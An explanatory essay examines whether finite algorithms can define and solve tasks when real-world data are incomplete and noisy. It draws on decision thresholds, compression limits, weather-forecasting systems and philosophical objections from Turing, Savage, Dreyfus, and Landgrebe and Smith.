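# Can a finite algorithm cope with real-world data? Incomplete data, noise and decision-making in AI

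## The argument and the terms it uses

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out step by step. Every artificial intelligence (AI) system is an algorithm in this sense, including the large neural networks behind today's chatbots. Such a network is a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic that uses a very long but finite table of stored numbers (its parameters), which an earlier procedure adjusted to fit examples. These systems have to act in a world that keeps producing cases nobody has seen before, and the records of that world have gaps and contain many measurements that are wrong or irrelevant. A recurring objection to AI is that machines, because they run finite algorithms, cannot cope with such a world, even in principle.

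The objection has no canonical statement. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have voiced parts of it, usually in passing. Written out in full, it comes to something like this:

1. Any algorithm is finite.
2. The data that describe the real world are unbounded, incomplete and noisy.
3. Defining a task precisely requires complete data about it.
4. Therefore no algorithm can define a real task precisely, and so no algorithm can solve one.

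Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is close enough to true that disputing it achieves little. The universe plainly contains more information than any hospital or company will ever store, even if physicists can argue about whether the amount is infinite. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 3, and whether that premise holds depends on what a "task" is.

### The terms, and a hospital example

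A finite algorithm is a program of fixed, finite length, and a trained model with its stored parameters counts as one. Such a program can handle an unlimited number of inputs. For example, the school method for long addition fits on a page and works for any two numbers. A finite program can also learn. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the worry that a learning machine is a contradiction, since its rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules governing the learning stay fixed, while learning changes lesser rules that have "only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change while it stays in place.

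A task consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible actions, and a loss, which is a number measuring how bad each action is in each situation. Someone can define all three before having data about any particular case, such as a patient, customer or car.

Take a hospital that uses a program to decide whether to treat a patient for a serious infection. Treatment costs 1, in whatever unit the hospital likes. An untreated infection costs 10. Treatment averts that loss entirely, so a treated patient costs 1 with or without an infection. The whole loss fits in a small table:

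| | Infection | No infection |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 10 | 0 |

At the moment of decision nobody knows which column the patient belongs in. Let *p* be the probability of infection in the light of whatever the record contains. The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by how probable each one is:

- Treating: 1 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1
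- Not treating: 10 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*

Treating has the lower expected loss when 1 is less than 10*p*, or when *p* is greater than 0.1. At exactly 0.1 the expected losses are equal. For a patient with *p* = 0.04, withholding treatment has an expected loss of 0.4 against 1 for treating, so the program should withhold it. For a patient with *p* = 0.3, the expected losses are 3 and 1, so it should treat. The threshold is the loss from treatment divided by the loss it prevents. If the loss from an untreated infection were 50 instead of 10, the threshold would drop to 0.02 and the hospital would treat many more people who turn out to have had nothing seriously wrong with them.

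A prior is the set of assumptions a system holds about which hypotheses are likelier before it sees the data in question. The hospital's program might start by assuming that 5 in every 100 feverish patients on this ward have the infection, which sets *p* at 0.05, and then raise or lower *p* as test results come in. Noise is variation in the data that the available inputs do not predict. If two patients have identical records and only one of them is infected, the difference between them is noise for this program. What counts as noise depends on the inputs, so a new blood test that told the two patients apart would reduce it. Missing data are values that exist, or would have existed under another decision, but that nobody recorded. Examples are the result of a test that no doctor ordered and what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. What anyone can do about a missing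 value depends a good deal on why it is missing.

To return to premise 3, the rule "treat when *p* exceeds 0.1" is precise. It gives one action for every value of *p* except 0.1, where the two actions tie, and specifying it took two actions, two states of the patient and four numbers. Gaps in the patient's data don't make the rule any vaguer, and the data don't have to yield an exact probability. If a doctor can say only that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, that rough estimate is enough to decide, because every value in the range is above the threshold. A range from 0.05 to 0.3 would not be enough, and more data might then be worth having.

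Premise 3 is false as stated, because this task is precisely defined even though its data are incomplete. A defender of the objection could still reply that the example leaves out the hard part, since someone had already divided a messy situation into "infection" and "no infection" and decided that one outcome was ten times as bad as another. They could also reply that a precise rule can give bad decisions when the probability put into it is wrong. If *p* is really 0.2 and the program estimates it at 0.05, the patient goes untreated at an expected loss of 2, when treatment would have meant a loss of 1. Both replies are fair, but they are different from the claim that a precise definition requires complete data, and the original wording makes them hard to tell apart.

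### Five claims in one argument

The phrase "complete data" is a problem because it can mean at least five things, and each meaning yields a separate claim about what algorithms cannot do.

When "complete" means including every detail, the claim is that the world's data are too rich to compress into a program of finite length. No two bodies are alike, and no program can store everything that distinguishes one from the next. Whether this matters depends on how much of the detail affects the loss. Turing discussed a similar but smaller problem, the objection that a digital computer moves in discrete steps and so cannot mimic a continuous system such as the nervous system. His example was a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine, asked for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it did not need to in order to imitate the analyser.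 It could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator who saw only the typed replies would find it very difficult to tell the machines apart.

"Complete" can also mean a full list of what might happen. The hospital's table has two columns, but these may not cover every possibility. A patient may arrive with a disease that no textbook describes, or the drug may run out halfway through the night. On this reading, the claim is that open situations can't be fully turned into defined problems, so whoever draws up the table will always leave something out.

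Another claim is that past cases alone cannot determine a general rule. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 old records, and two rules for estimating *p* fit all of them equally well. One uses temperature and a blood count, and the other uses temperature and the patient's ward. The next patient has a normal blood count but is on a ward with many infections, so the rules lead to opposite recommendations. The records cannot show which rule to follow. "Complete data" would here have to include all future cases, which nobody ever has, so the choice must depend on something other than the data, namely the prior.

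Data can also be incomplete because a result is missing from a patient's record. The hospital may have a well-defined task and a sound rule for turning test results into probabilities, but still lack the one result that would distinguish a patient with a probability of 0.04 from one with a probability of 0.3.

Finally, the instruction itself may be incomplete. The loss table leaves out the small harm that each course of treatment does to future patients through antibiotic resistance, and the possibility that a patient doesn't want the drug. A program could minimise the loss in the table and still do things that nobody at the hospital would endorse. An instruction is complete in this sense only if it covers everything that the people giving it care about.

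These claims are independent enough that answering one may not answer another. A bigger computer helps with storing detail but can't recover the result of a test that nobody ordered. Ordering the test doesn't help if the loss table contains the wrong values. "Define" and "solve" also mean different things in the conclusion. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, every piece is in plain view and there is no noise, yet nobody has worked out perfect play from the opening position. A fair coin can be described completely in one line, but past data doesn't help anyone predict the next toss.

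Few of these difficulties have to do with the algorithm being finite. An infinitely long program would still lack the missing blood test, still have to choose between two rules that fit the same 10,000 records, and still follow a bad instruction if given one. Premise 1 matters only to the complaint about compression and, arguably, to the one about listing every possibility in advance. The other difficulties apply to anyone who decides on limited evidence, including the doctor.

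### Who has made the argument

Turing gave the best-known early version of the argument, under the heading "The Argument from Informality of Behaviour", in order to reject it. In his example, a driver has a rule to stop at red lights and go at green ones, but a fault makes both appear together. It may be safest to stop, but that decision may cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that it appears impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. His opponents reason that a man with a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, that men have no such rules, and that men are therefore not machines. Turing rejected this reasoning, which is fallacious because even if everything that follows a complete set of rules is a machine, something without such rules may be a machine too.

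Turing thought the argument was appealing because it confused two kinds of rule. Rules of conduct are precepts a person can consciously follow, like stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument becomes valid if it refers to laws of behaviour instead of rules of conduct, because Turing granted that something without any such laws would not be a machine. But anyone making the argument would then have to show that there are no such laws, and Turing pointed out that no amount of searching could establish that. As an illustration, he described a small program of his on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He would "defy anyone" to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried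 number.

Turing's reply works well against someone who infers from the lack of a rule book that there is no mechanism. It helps an engineer less, because knowing that some law governs a good driver's behaviour does not tell you what the law is. The Manchester program follows a short, finite rule that observers cannot recover from its outputs. Turing used it to defend machines against the claim about open situations, but it also illustrates the claim that finite data do not determine a rule.

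The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the point about open situations much further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that human skill rests on a grasp of the situation that formal rules do not capture. Similar views appear throughout *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of people's reasons for not worrying about dangerous AI. One sceptic in the survey holds that intelligence is a jumble of task-specific tricks without a "nice crisp formalization". Others hold that people know more than they can tell, and that nobody can program walking because nobody can fully explain how to do it. Turing's learning machine already partly answers this, since a teacher can supply examples and corrections without stating the rule. The computer scientist Peter Bentley, also cited in the survey, claims that no algorithm can outperform all others on all problems, which bears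 on the question of how a learner gets from finite data to a rule.

The complaint about bad data also appears in the survey's passage about jobs. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list three reasons sceptics have given for thinking that mass unemployment has been delayed. One is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what comes easily to people is often hard for machines and vice versa. Another is that nobody can see why many models recommend what they do. The third is that algorithms are vulnerable to unusual circumstances and to "unclean or incomplete data", so a skilled human has to step in.

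All three come from Johnson and Ruane (2017), *Jobs in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Project Syndicate commentary by two MIT academics. Their claim is milder than the objection set out above. Johnson and Ruane wrote that the algorithms of the day were becoming very good at finding patterns in large data sets, such as objects in videos or fraudulent card payments. They thought them "much less effective" in unusual circumstances, or where data were scarce or a bit noisy, and added that this was "just the state of technology today". That remark is about how well certain systems performed in 2017, not about what is possible in principle or about defining tasks. Concluding from it that no algorithm can handle real problems requires something like premise 3, which Johnson and Ruane did not assert.

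In their survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that none of the three reasons describes a permanent barrier. They write that unclean data are a problem and a risk of their own, and that resolving this problem will make machines even more powerful. This is a fair answer to Johnson and Ruane, though slightly beside the point, since they never called the barrier permanent. It is a weak answer to the general objection because it treats bad data as a single defect that engineers will eventually clean up. Some defects can be cleaned up. For example, a program can flag a temperature that a nurse typed in as 388 instead of 38.8. But cleaning the data can't supply the result of a test that nobody ordered, or a loss that nobody thought to put in the loss table.

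## How much of the world's data a finite program can capture

The claim that the world's data are too rich for a finite program has an exact mathematical form. In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and others proposed measuring the information in a string x of zeros and ones by the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. This length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x). A million zeros have a very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million binary digits of π, which look random but follow from a short formula. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can output it. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

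### Most strings cannot be shortened

Simple counting proves that incompressible strings are the rule. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Anyone who wants to shorten one of them by more than 10 bits needs a program of at most n − 11 bits, and the number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so programs more than 10 bits shorter than their output can produce fewer than 2^(n−10) of the 2^n strings of length n, or fewer than 1 in 1,024. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Better compression software can't change this, because the limit depends only on how many short programs there are.

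Nor can anyone write a program that computes K for every string. Suppose someone had one. They could then write a search program that goes through all strings in order of length, measures each, and outputs the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The search program would be short: the measuring routine, a loop, and about 20 bits to write down the number one million. So a program far shorter than a million bits would output a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. (If the measuring routine is itself longer than a million bits, a bigger number does the same job.)

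In practice, the size of a zip file gives an upper limit on K, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, but nobody has a general way to rule out a shorter program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a related theorem by Gregory Chaitin. Any formal proof system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and it can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above that limit, even though nearly all long strings do.

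The strongest form of the compression claim builds on the counting proof. A model that takes up c bits can reproduce only data whose complexity is about c or less, and almost all possible data sets longer than c are more complex than that. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind chatbots. For example, there are about a million possible yes-or-no questions that are 20 bits long, and so about 2^1,000,000 possible answer keys. Programs of up to 500,000 bits can match fewer than 2^500,001 of those keys, a tiny fraction. A bigger model helps only until the questions get longer, because each extra bit doubles the number of questions.

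This is correct, and it matters for arbitrary facts. The birth dates of everyone alive take about 15 bits each, or 15 gigabytes in all, and no formula will shrink that list by much. A model with less storage than that has to get some of the dates wrong or look them up. But the proof treats every possible answer key as equally likely, while the world's data have patterns. Body temperatures stay within a few degrees of each other, and fevers tend to go with infections. The proof also requires the model to reproduce the data, which is rarely what anyone needs.

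### Reproducing data and predicting them

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has 1,000 old records, each showing only whether the patient had the infection, and 100 of them did. Writing down a 0 or 1 for each patient takes 1,000 bits. A better code uses the fact that infections are rare. It spends log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits on each infected patient and log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.152 bits on each of the others:

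100 × 3.32 + 900 × 0.152 ≈ 469 bits.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved that no code can do better on average for data of this kind. The 469 bits record which patients had the infection. That record is of no use for the next patient, for whom the program needs the infection rate.

Storing the rate as an exact count from 0 to 1,000 takes about 10 bits. But a sample of 1,000 gives the underlying rate only to within about one percentage point either way (the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095), so the last digits of the count are mostly chance. Five bits can pick out one of 32 evenly spaced rates, and the nearest to 10% is 3/32, or about 9.4%. This rounding barely lengthens the code, which needs 469.3 bits for the same records when built for 9.4%. It also does little harm to decisions, even though the hospital's treatment threshold is a probability of 0.1. If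 the true rate were 10.5% and the program rounded it to 9.4%, it would withhold treatment. The expected loss would be 1.05 per patient, compared with 1 if it had treated them.

A two-part code puts both pieces together. It first describes a model H and then describes whatever the model leaves unpredicted. The best model is the one with the smallest total,

L(H) − log₂ P(data | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the model and P(data | H) is the probability that the model gives to the data. Jorma Rissanen called this the minimum description length principle. The table applies it to the hospital, on the assumption that the patients come in equal numbers from two wards with infection rates of 5% and 15%.

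| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient is a fair coin toss | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One infection rate | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| A rate for each ward | 10 | 449 | 459 |
| A list of every result | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The second rate takes 5 bits to describe and saves 20, so it is worth including. If the wards' rates had been 9.5% and 10.5%, the second rate would have saved less than one bit, and the description would have been shorter without it. The remaining 449 bits are noise, at least until the hospital has a better test.

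A program can also discard information on purpose. A compressed photograph drops detail that viewers hardly notice, and Shannon worked out how many bits such lossy compression needs for a given amount of error. If the hospital will accept 50 wrong entries in its 1,000 records, it needs only about 183 bits instead of 469. If it will accept 100 wrong entries, it needs none, because "nobody was infected" already meets that standard. This is a terrible summary for a hospital because the standard counts all errors equally, while the loss table puts a missed infection at 10 and a needless treatment at 1. How much detail a program must keep depends on the loss, which is not part of the counting proof.

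### Every model errs somewhere

Another theorem seems to close off this escape, since it concerns wrong answers instead of imperfect copies. Mohsin and colleagues prove that for any list of models that a computer could generate one after another, there is a set of correct answers on which every model on the list makes at least one mistake. Their method is the diagonal argument, which goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. Write the models down the side of a table and the queries along the top, and fill in what each model answers:

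| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on query 1, model 2 on query 2, and so on, however long the list is. Including every stage of every model's training doesn't prevent this, because each stage is another row. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't prevent it either, because the pair is also a row.

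So for the models on the list, there is a set of correct answers on which every model makes a mistake. But the proof constructs those answers, the bottom row, from the models' own outputs so that each model fails, and nothing suggests that the facts of medicine or geography depend on models' outputs in this way. The proof also guarantees only at least one error per model, which is consistent with a system being wrong once in a trillion answers or half the time.

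Mohsin and colleagues also have a result about real questions, those asking whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer all of these questions correctly, so any model forced to answer yes or no to each must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only finitely often, adding a finite table of corrections would produce a program that answers them all. A model allowed to say "I don't know" could leave questions unanswered instead of getting them wrong. Mohsin and colleagues call such errors pervasive, but this does not follow, because infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only ten among the whole numbers from 1 to a billion. To find out how often a model errs on the questions people ask, researchers have to test it on those questions.

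### Finite, but how large?

One reply to the compression claim is that the world is also finite. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold no more than about 10^120 bits. This limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so Hibbard estimates that 10^124 bits will be enough for the next trillion years. He therefore models an agent's surroundings as a program with fixed memory, in which every loop runs a preset number of times.

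Programs of this kind always stop, which removes the obstacle that makes Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable. Hibbard shows that an agent could then find the best model of its past observations in finite time. The agent starts with a program that simply lists the observations. Hibbard scores programs partly by their brevity, as in a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed, so a longer program can't beat this one. The agent then tries every program up to that length and keeps the best.

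Hibbard points out that this search is impractical. For a history of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, there are about 10^301 programs to try, and a universe of 10^120 bits could not store a list of them. The finiteness reply refutes the literal claim that finite programs can't match an infinite world, but it doesn't help anyone who has to build the program.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes the same point with conversation. He assumes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them is satisfied that the other is conscious. A finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length and what a particular person would say next in each. A program that talks exactly like that person therefore exists in the mathematical sense, though it would be far too large to fit in the observable universe.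 Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks machines can't hold a human conversation has to argue about the resources required, because computability is already settled.

The hospital faces a small version of this problem. If a record has 300 yes-or-no entries, a table with one row for each possible record has about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A formula that gives each entry a weight and adds up the weighted entries needs only 300 numbers, but it works only if the entries combine in a regular way.

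The compression claim can survive as the claim that no program much smaller than the giant table can handle real tasks. Aaronson considers this possibility for conversation and finds no compelling evidence for it, but adds that nobody could hope to prove it with current mathematics even if it were true. He also credits Gil Kalai with a subtler version, in which a compact program exists but finding it would take an astronomical amount of computing. Today's chatbots can converse and are far smaller than the table, so the pessimistic version looks much weaker than it did in 2011, though it could still hold for some narrower task.

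### Structure that a limited learner can find

A program is limited by the number of steps it has time to run, as well as by its length. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are only 256 rules. Yet some of these rules produce patterns that nobody knows how to predict except by working through every step. Stephen Wolfram called this property computational irreducibility.

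Finzi and colleagues trained small language models to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which gives simple repeating patterns, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30, they never did better than chance. Rule 54 produces small moving shapes that collide in regular ways, and the models kept improving slowly on it with more training.

A laptop can run 48 steps of rule 30 almost instantly, using an eight-bit description of the rule. The models failed because they had to produce the answer in fewer computational steps than the rule appears to need. In a related experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some models write out intermediate rows before the final one. With little computing power, these models did worse than those that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of computing power, they suddenly did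 much better, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

To measure what a learner with a limited budget can get out of data, Finzi and colleagues define two quantities. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that makes this sum smallest:

(length of P) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

This is the two-part code again, with a time limit. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures structure. The other term, the *time-bounded entropy*, measures what still looks random to a learner with that time limit. For the hospital's single column of results, the epiplexity is a few bits for the rate plus a small fixed number for the program, and the time-bounded entropy is about 469 bits.

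The two measures part company with Kolmogorov complexity on pseudorandom numbers, which a computer produces by expanding a short secret seed into a long string. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the seed and a short program reproduce it. For a learner without the seed and without time to search for it, the string has almost maximal entropy and almost no structure. (This rests on the standard but unproven assumption behind modern cryptography that such generators exist.)

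Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their less compute-intensive method records how many bits a network needs to encode each new piece of data just before training on it, then adds up how far each count exceeds the final level. The total is small for random data, because the network never improves, and for trivial data, because it improves at once. The estimate is rough, usually several times larger than the one from a more rigorous method, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

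Finzi and colleagues used the rigorous method to compare web text, chess games and small images. Structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in all three. Text had the most structure and images had the least, with over 99% of the images' information in the unpredictable values of individual pixels. The objection is right that a program of practical size leaves out nearly everything. This may do no harm if most of what it leaves out is pixel noise, but it may also do a lot of harm, since a shadow a few pixels wide on an X-ray can matter more than the rest of the picture. Finzi and colleagues state explicitly that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to any task.

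They also found that a learner with limited computation may need a longer program than the one that generated the data. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes, and with unlimited time a short program could find perfect play by searching every continuation. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, needed tens of millions of parameters to play well in a reasonable time. The extra length replaces computation that the system doesn't have time to do. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea to markets, where a risk model can learn something about crises from simulated crashes because it receives only the price paths and has to infer their structure.

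### The test of the weather

Weather forecasting is a hard practical case, because the atmosphere is chaotic and the observations are patchy and noisy. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The standard example is three short equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection. Errors in this model grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each "Lyapunov time", so a forecaster loses about 1.44 bits of information about the state over each one. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds about 10 bits, which extends the forecast by only about seven Lyapunov times.

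Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict this system 30 Lyapunov times ahead from a starting state given to 10 bits of precision. Having the starting state made almost no difference to the model's score. The model could not predict where the system would be on a given occasion, but it did learn roughly how often the system visits each region, a distribution shaped like a butterfly.

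Weather forecasts start from readings taken by weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites, which leave large parts of the atmosphere unmeasured at any moment. Data assimilation combines these readings with a short forecast from a physics model to estimate the weather at every point on a global grid. Machine-learning forecasting systems take that estimate as their input.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, trained a neural network at Google DeepMind on such estimates from 1979 to 2018. GenCast takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state 12 hours earlier, then refines random noise in repeated passes until it looks like plausible weather 12 hours ahead. It treats the result as the new current state and repeats the process, reaching 15 days after 30 steps. Different noise produces a different forecast, and 50 runs make an ensemble. If 10 of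 the 50 runs predict a storm in a city, the forecast probability is 20%. Price and colleagues also varied the starting estimate slightly between runs to allow for errors in it.

A single snapshot of the atmosphere in this format is roughly 87 million numbers (84 quantities at each of about a million grid points), while GenCast has about 57 million parameters. That is far too few to reproduce 40 years of weather, but forecasting doesn't require it to. Price and colleagues tested GenCast on 2019, a year outside its training data, against ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the leading system at the time. An ensemble scored better if its members were near what happened and worse if they bunched in the wrong place. GenCast did better on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. The spread of its ensembles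 also generally matched the size of its errors.

Price and colleagues also calculated the forecasts' economic value to someone who has to act on them, using the same threshold rule as the hospital. In their example, sending out relief supplies before an extreme heatwave costs a twentieth as much as the harm from being unprepared, so the threshold is 0.05. For a heatwave the next day, GenCast's forecasts had 1.9 times the economic value of ENS's, on a scale where a forecast based on long-run averages scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

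In this comparison, Price and colleagues scored each system against the reconstruction of the weather it had started from, so the two systems were judged against different data. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, later scored a fine-tuned GenCast and ENS against the same operational data for 2023, and GenCast kept its advantage. Their own system, FGN, then beat GenCast on most measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. FGN consists of four separately trained networks, so that differences among their forecasts reflect what the training data left uncertain. Within each network, 32 random numbers alter the calculation to produce different forecasts. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute. ECMWF began running its own learned system, AIFS, operationally in 2025. The ensemble version of AIFS trains on a similar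 score but feeds in randomness separately at each location.

Chaos limits how far ahead all of these systems can forecast. GenCast and FGN both stop at 15 days, and meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks, an estimate that goes back to Lorenz in 1969. If errors doubled every two days, a starting estimate eight times as accurate would add six days to the forecast. Lorenz argued that the real gain is smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones, so each further improvement adds less time than the one before. An infinitely long program with the same observations would have the same limit. Beyond that limit, a forecaster can still give the chance of frost in Berlin on a January night, but bases it almost entirely on past Januaries, perhaps with a small correction for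 slow influences such as ocean temperatures.

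## Whether open-ended situations can be turned into defined problems

GenCast's designers defined its weather-forecasting problem before training began by choosing 84 quantities, a grid of points and a way of scoring the results. Many real situations come without such a definition, as when a patient's disease fits neither column of the hospital's loss table. The claim about open-ended situations is that they have to be turned into defined problems before an algorithm can start, and that no algorithm can do this first step.

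### Small worlds and the frame problem

The statistician Leonard Savage drew the distinction behind this claim in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding work of decision theory. In his example, someone making an omelette has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. The sixth egg may be rotten, and there are three things to do with it:

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
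| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

This is a small world, a situation for which someone can list every state, option and outcome beforehand. In a large world nobody can. (Savage's own term was "grand world", by which he meant the world in full detail.)

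Savage's theory identifies the best option once someone has laid out the options and the possible states of the world. He thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to a whole life, because a person would have to compare every policy for the rest of their days in every possible state of the world. He thought even a picnic was too complicated to plan this way. People therefore have to define simplified situations, which he called "small worlds", and make decisions within them. Savage admitted that he could not say how to choose a small world, and suspected that it came down to judgement and experience. Critics of AI now point to this same gap, which Savage acknowledged applies to people too.

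The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a related difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), when they wanted a program to reason in formal logic about the results of actions. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because logic alone does not imply that things stay as they were. With *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, a programmer might have to write *n* × *m* statements about what does not change. A hospital robot with 200 actions and 5,000 facts could need a million of them, most of them like "taking a temperature does not alter the patient's blood group". McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

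Logicians have largely solved that version of the problem. In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed one rule for each fact: it holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it held before and the action does not make it false. The robot then needs 5,000 rules instead of a million statements.

Philosophers took over the name for a bigger problem, which is how a system knows which facts matter without checking them all. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates it with a fable. A robot must rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build another robot that considers every side effect of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their next robot knows that it should ignore irrelevant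 effects, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing thousands of things to ignore. Reiter's rules don't help here, because they cover what an action changes, not which changes are worth considering.

### Dreyfus and the background nobody lists

Relevance is a central theme of Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*, and one of his examples is betting on a horse race. Age, jockey and past results usually matter, and a program that considered only these might bet better than most people. But the result may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. Human bettors don't know everything either, but they recognize that such a fact matters when they come across it.

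A program that works from explicit rules would need a store of facts about allergies and quarrels, and a rule for deciding which of them apply to this race. Which facts apply depends on the situation, so the program must first recognise the situation. It can do that only from facts, so it needs another rule for deciding which facts identify a situation, and this regress has no natural end. Dreyfus thought people avoid it because they never start from neutral facts. Some features of a scene already stand out to them as important, because they have bodies that get hungry and tired, they want things, and they grew up among other people's habits. Most of this background was never in anyone's head as statements, so nobody can write it all down for a machine.

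This was a strong argument against the AI of 1972, which ran on facts and rules that programmers typed in, but it is much weaker against systems that learn. If the hospital trains a program on records with 300 entries each, training pushes the weight on a patient's locker number towards zero without anyone writing a rule about it, because the number doesn't help to predict infection.

Language models go further, because they work out relevance afresh for each text. In the standard design, the network scores each word against every earlier word, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the earlier words in those proportions. Training sets the numbers that produce the scores. The jockey's quarrel can then affect a prediction about the race and have almost no effect on one about the weather at the track. This avoids a regress, because the network has no separate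 rule for deciding which rule to apply. But the network still checks every pair of words, and a text of 100,000 words has about 5 billion pairs, each scored many times over. The practical answer to Dennett's fable has been to make each check take so little computation that a machine can run it on all the text it is given.

In his introduction to the 1992 edition, Dreyfus granted that neural networks need no list of rules, but argued that a network would generalise in ways people find absurd unless its needs and body were enough like theirs.

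Other critics answer that the designers had already framed the problem before any learning took place. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make this point about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players at the board game Go. DeepMind's engineers gave the software "carefully packaged examples" of play, which it could not have found for itself. The point is right about Go and also about the hospital program, since somebody decided which 300 entries to record, and an allergy that nobody records gets no weight. It is weaker for language models. People chose the text and the goal of predicting it, but the text covers nearly everything people write about, including goldenrod.

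### Complex systems and the copy of a brain

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, think that Dreyfus was right but lacked a mathematical argument. Theirs concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in outline it runs:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
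3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" mainly in the mathematical sense, as it is impossible for any program to solve Turing's halting problem. They also apply the conclusion to the intelligence of crows.

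*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) gives their most compact case for step 4 and argues that machines can't have even the intelligence of bees. A mathematical model starts from a fixed list of variables, but a complex system can acquire new ones, as a child does on learning to swim. This is the problem of the large world in mathematical form. Complex systems are also non-ergodic, which roughly means that watching one for longer doesn't reveal stable frequencies. Their example is a school playground, where patterns emerge but may change at any time for countless reasons. Finally, the parts of a complex system behave differently in different surroundings.

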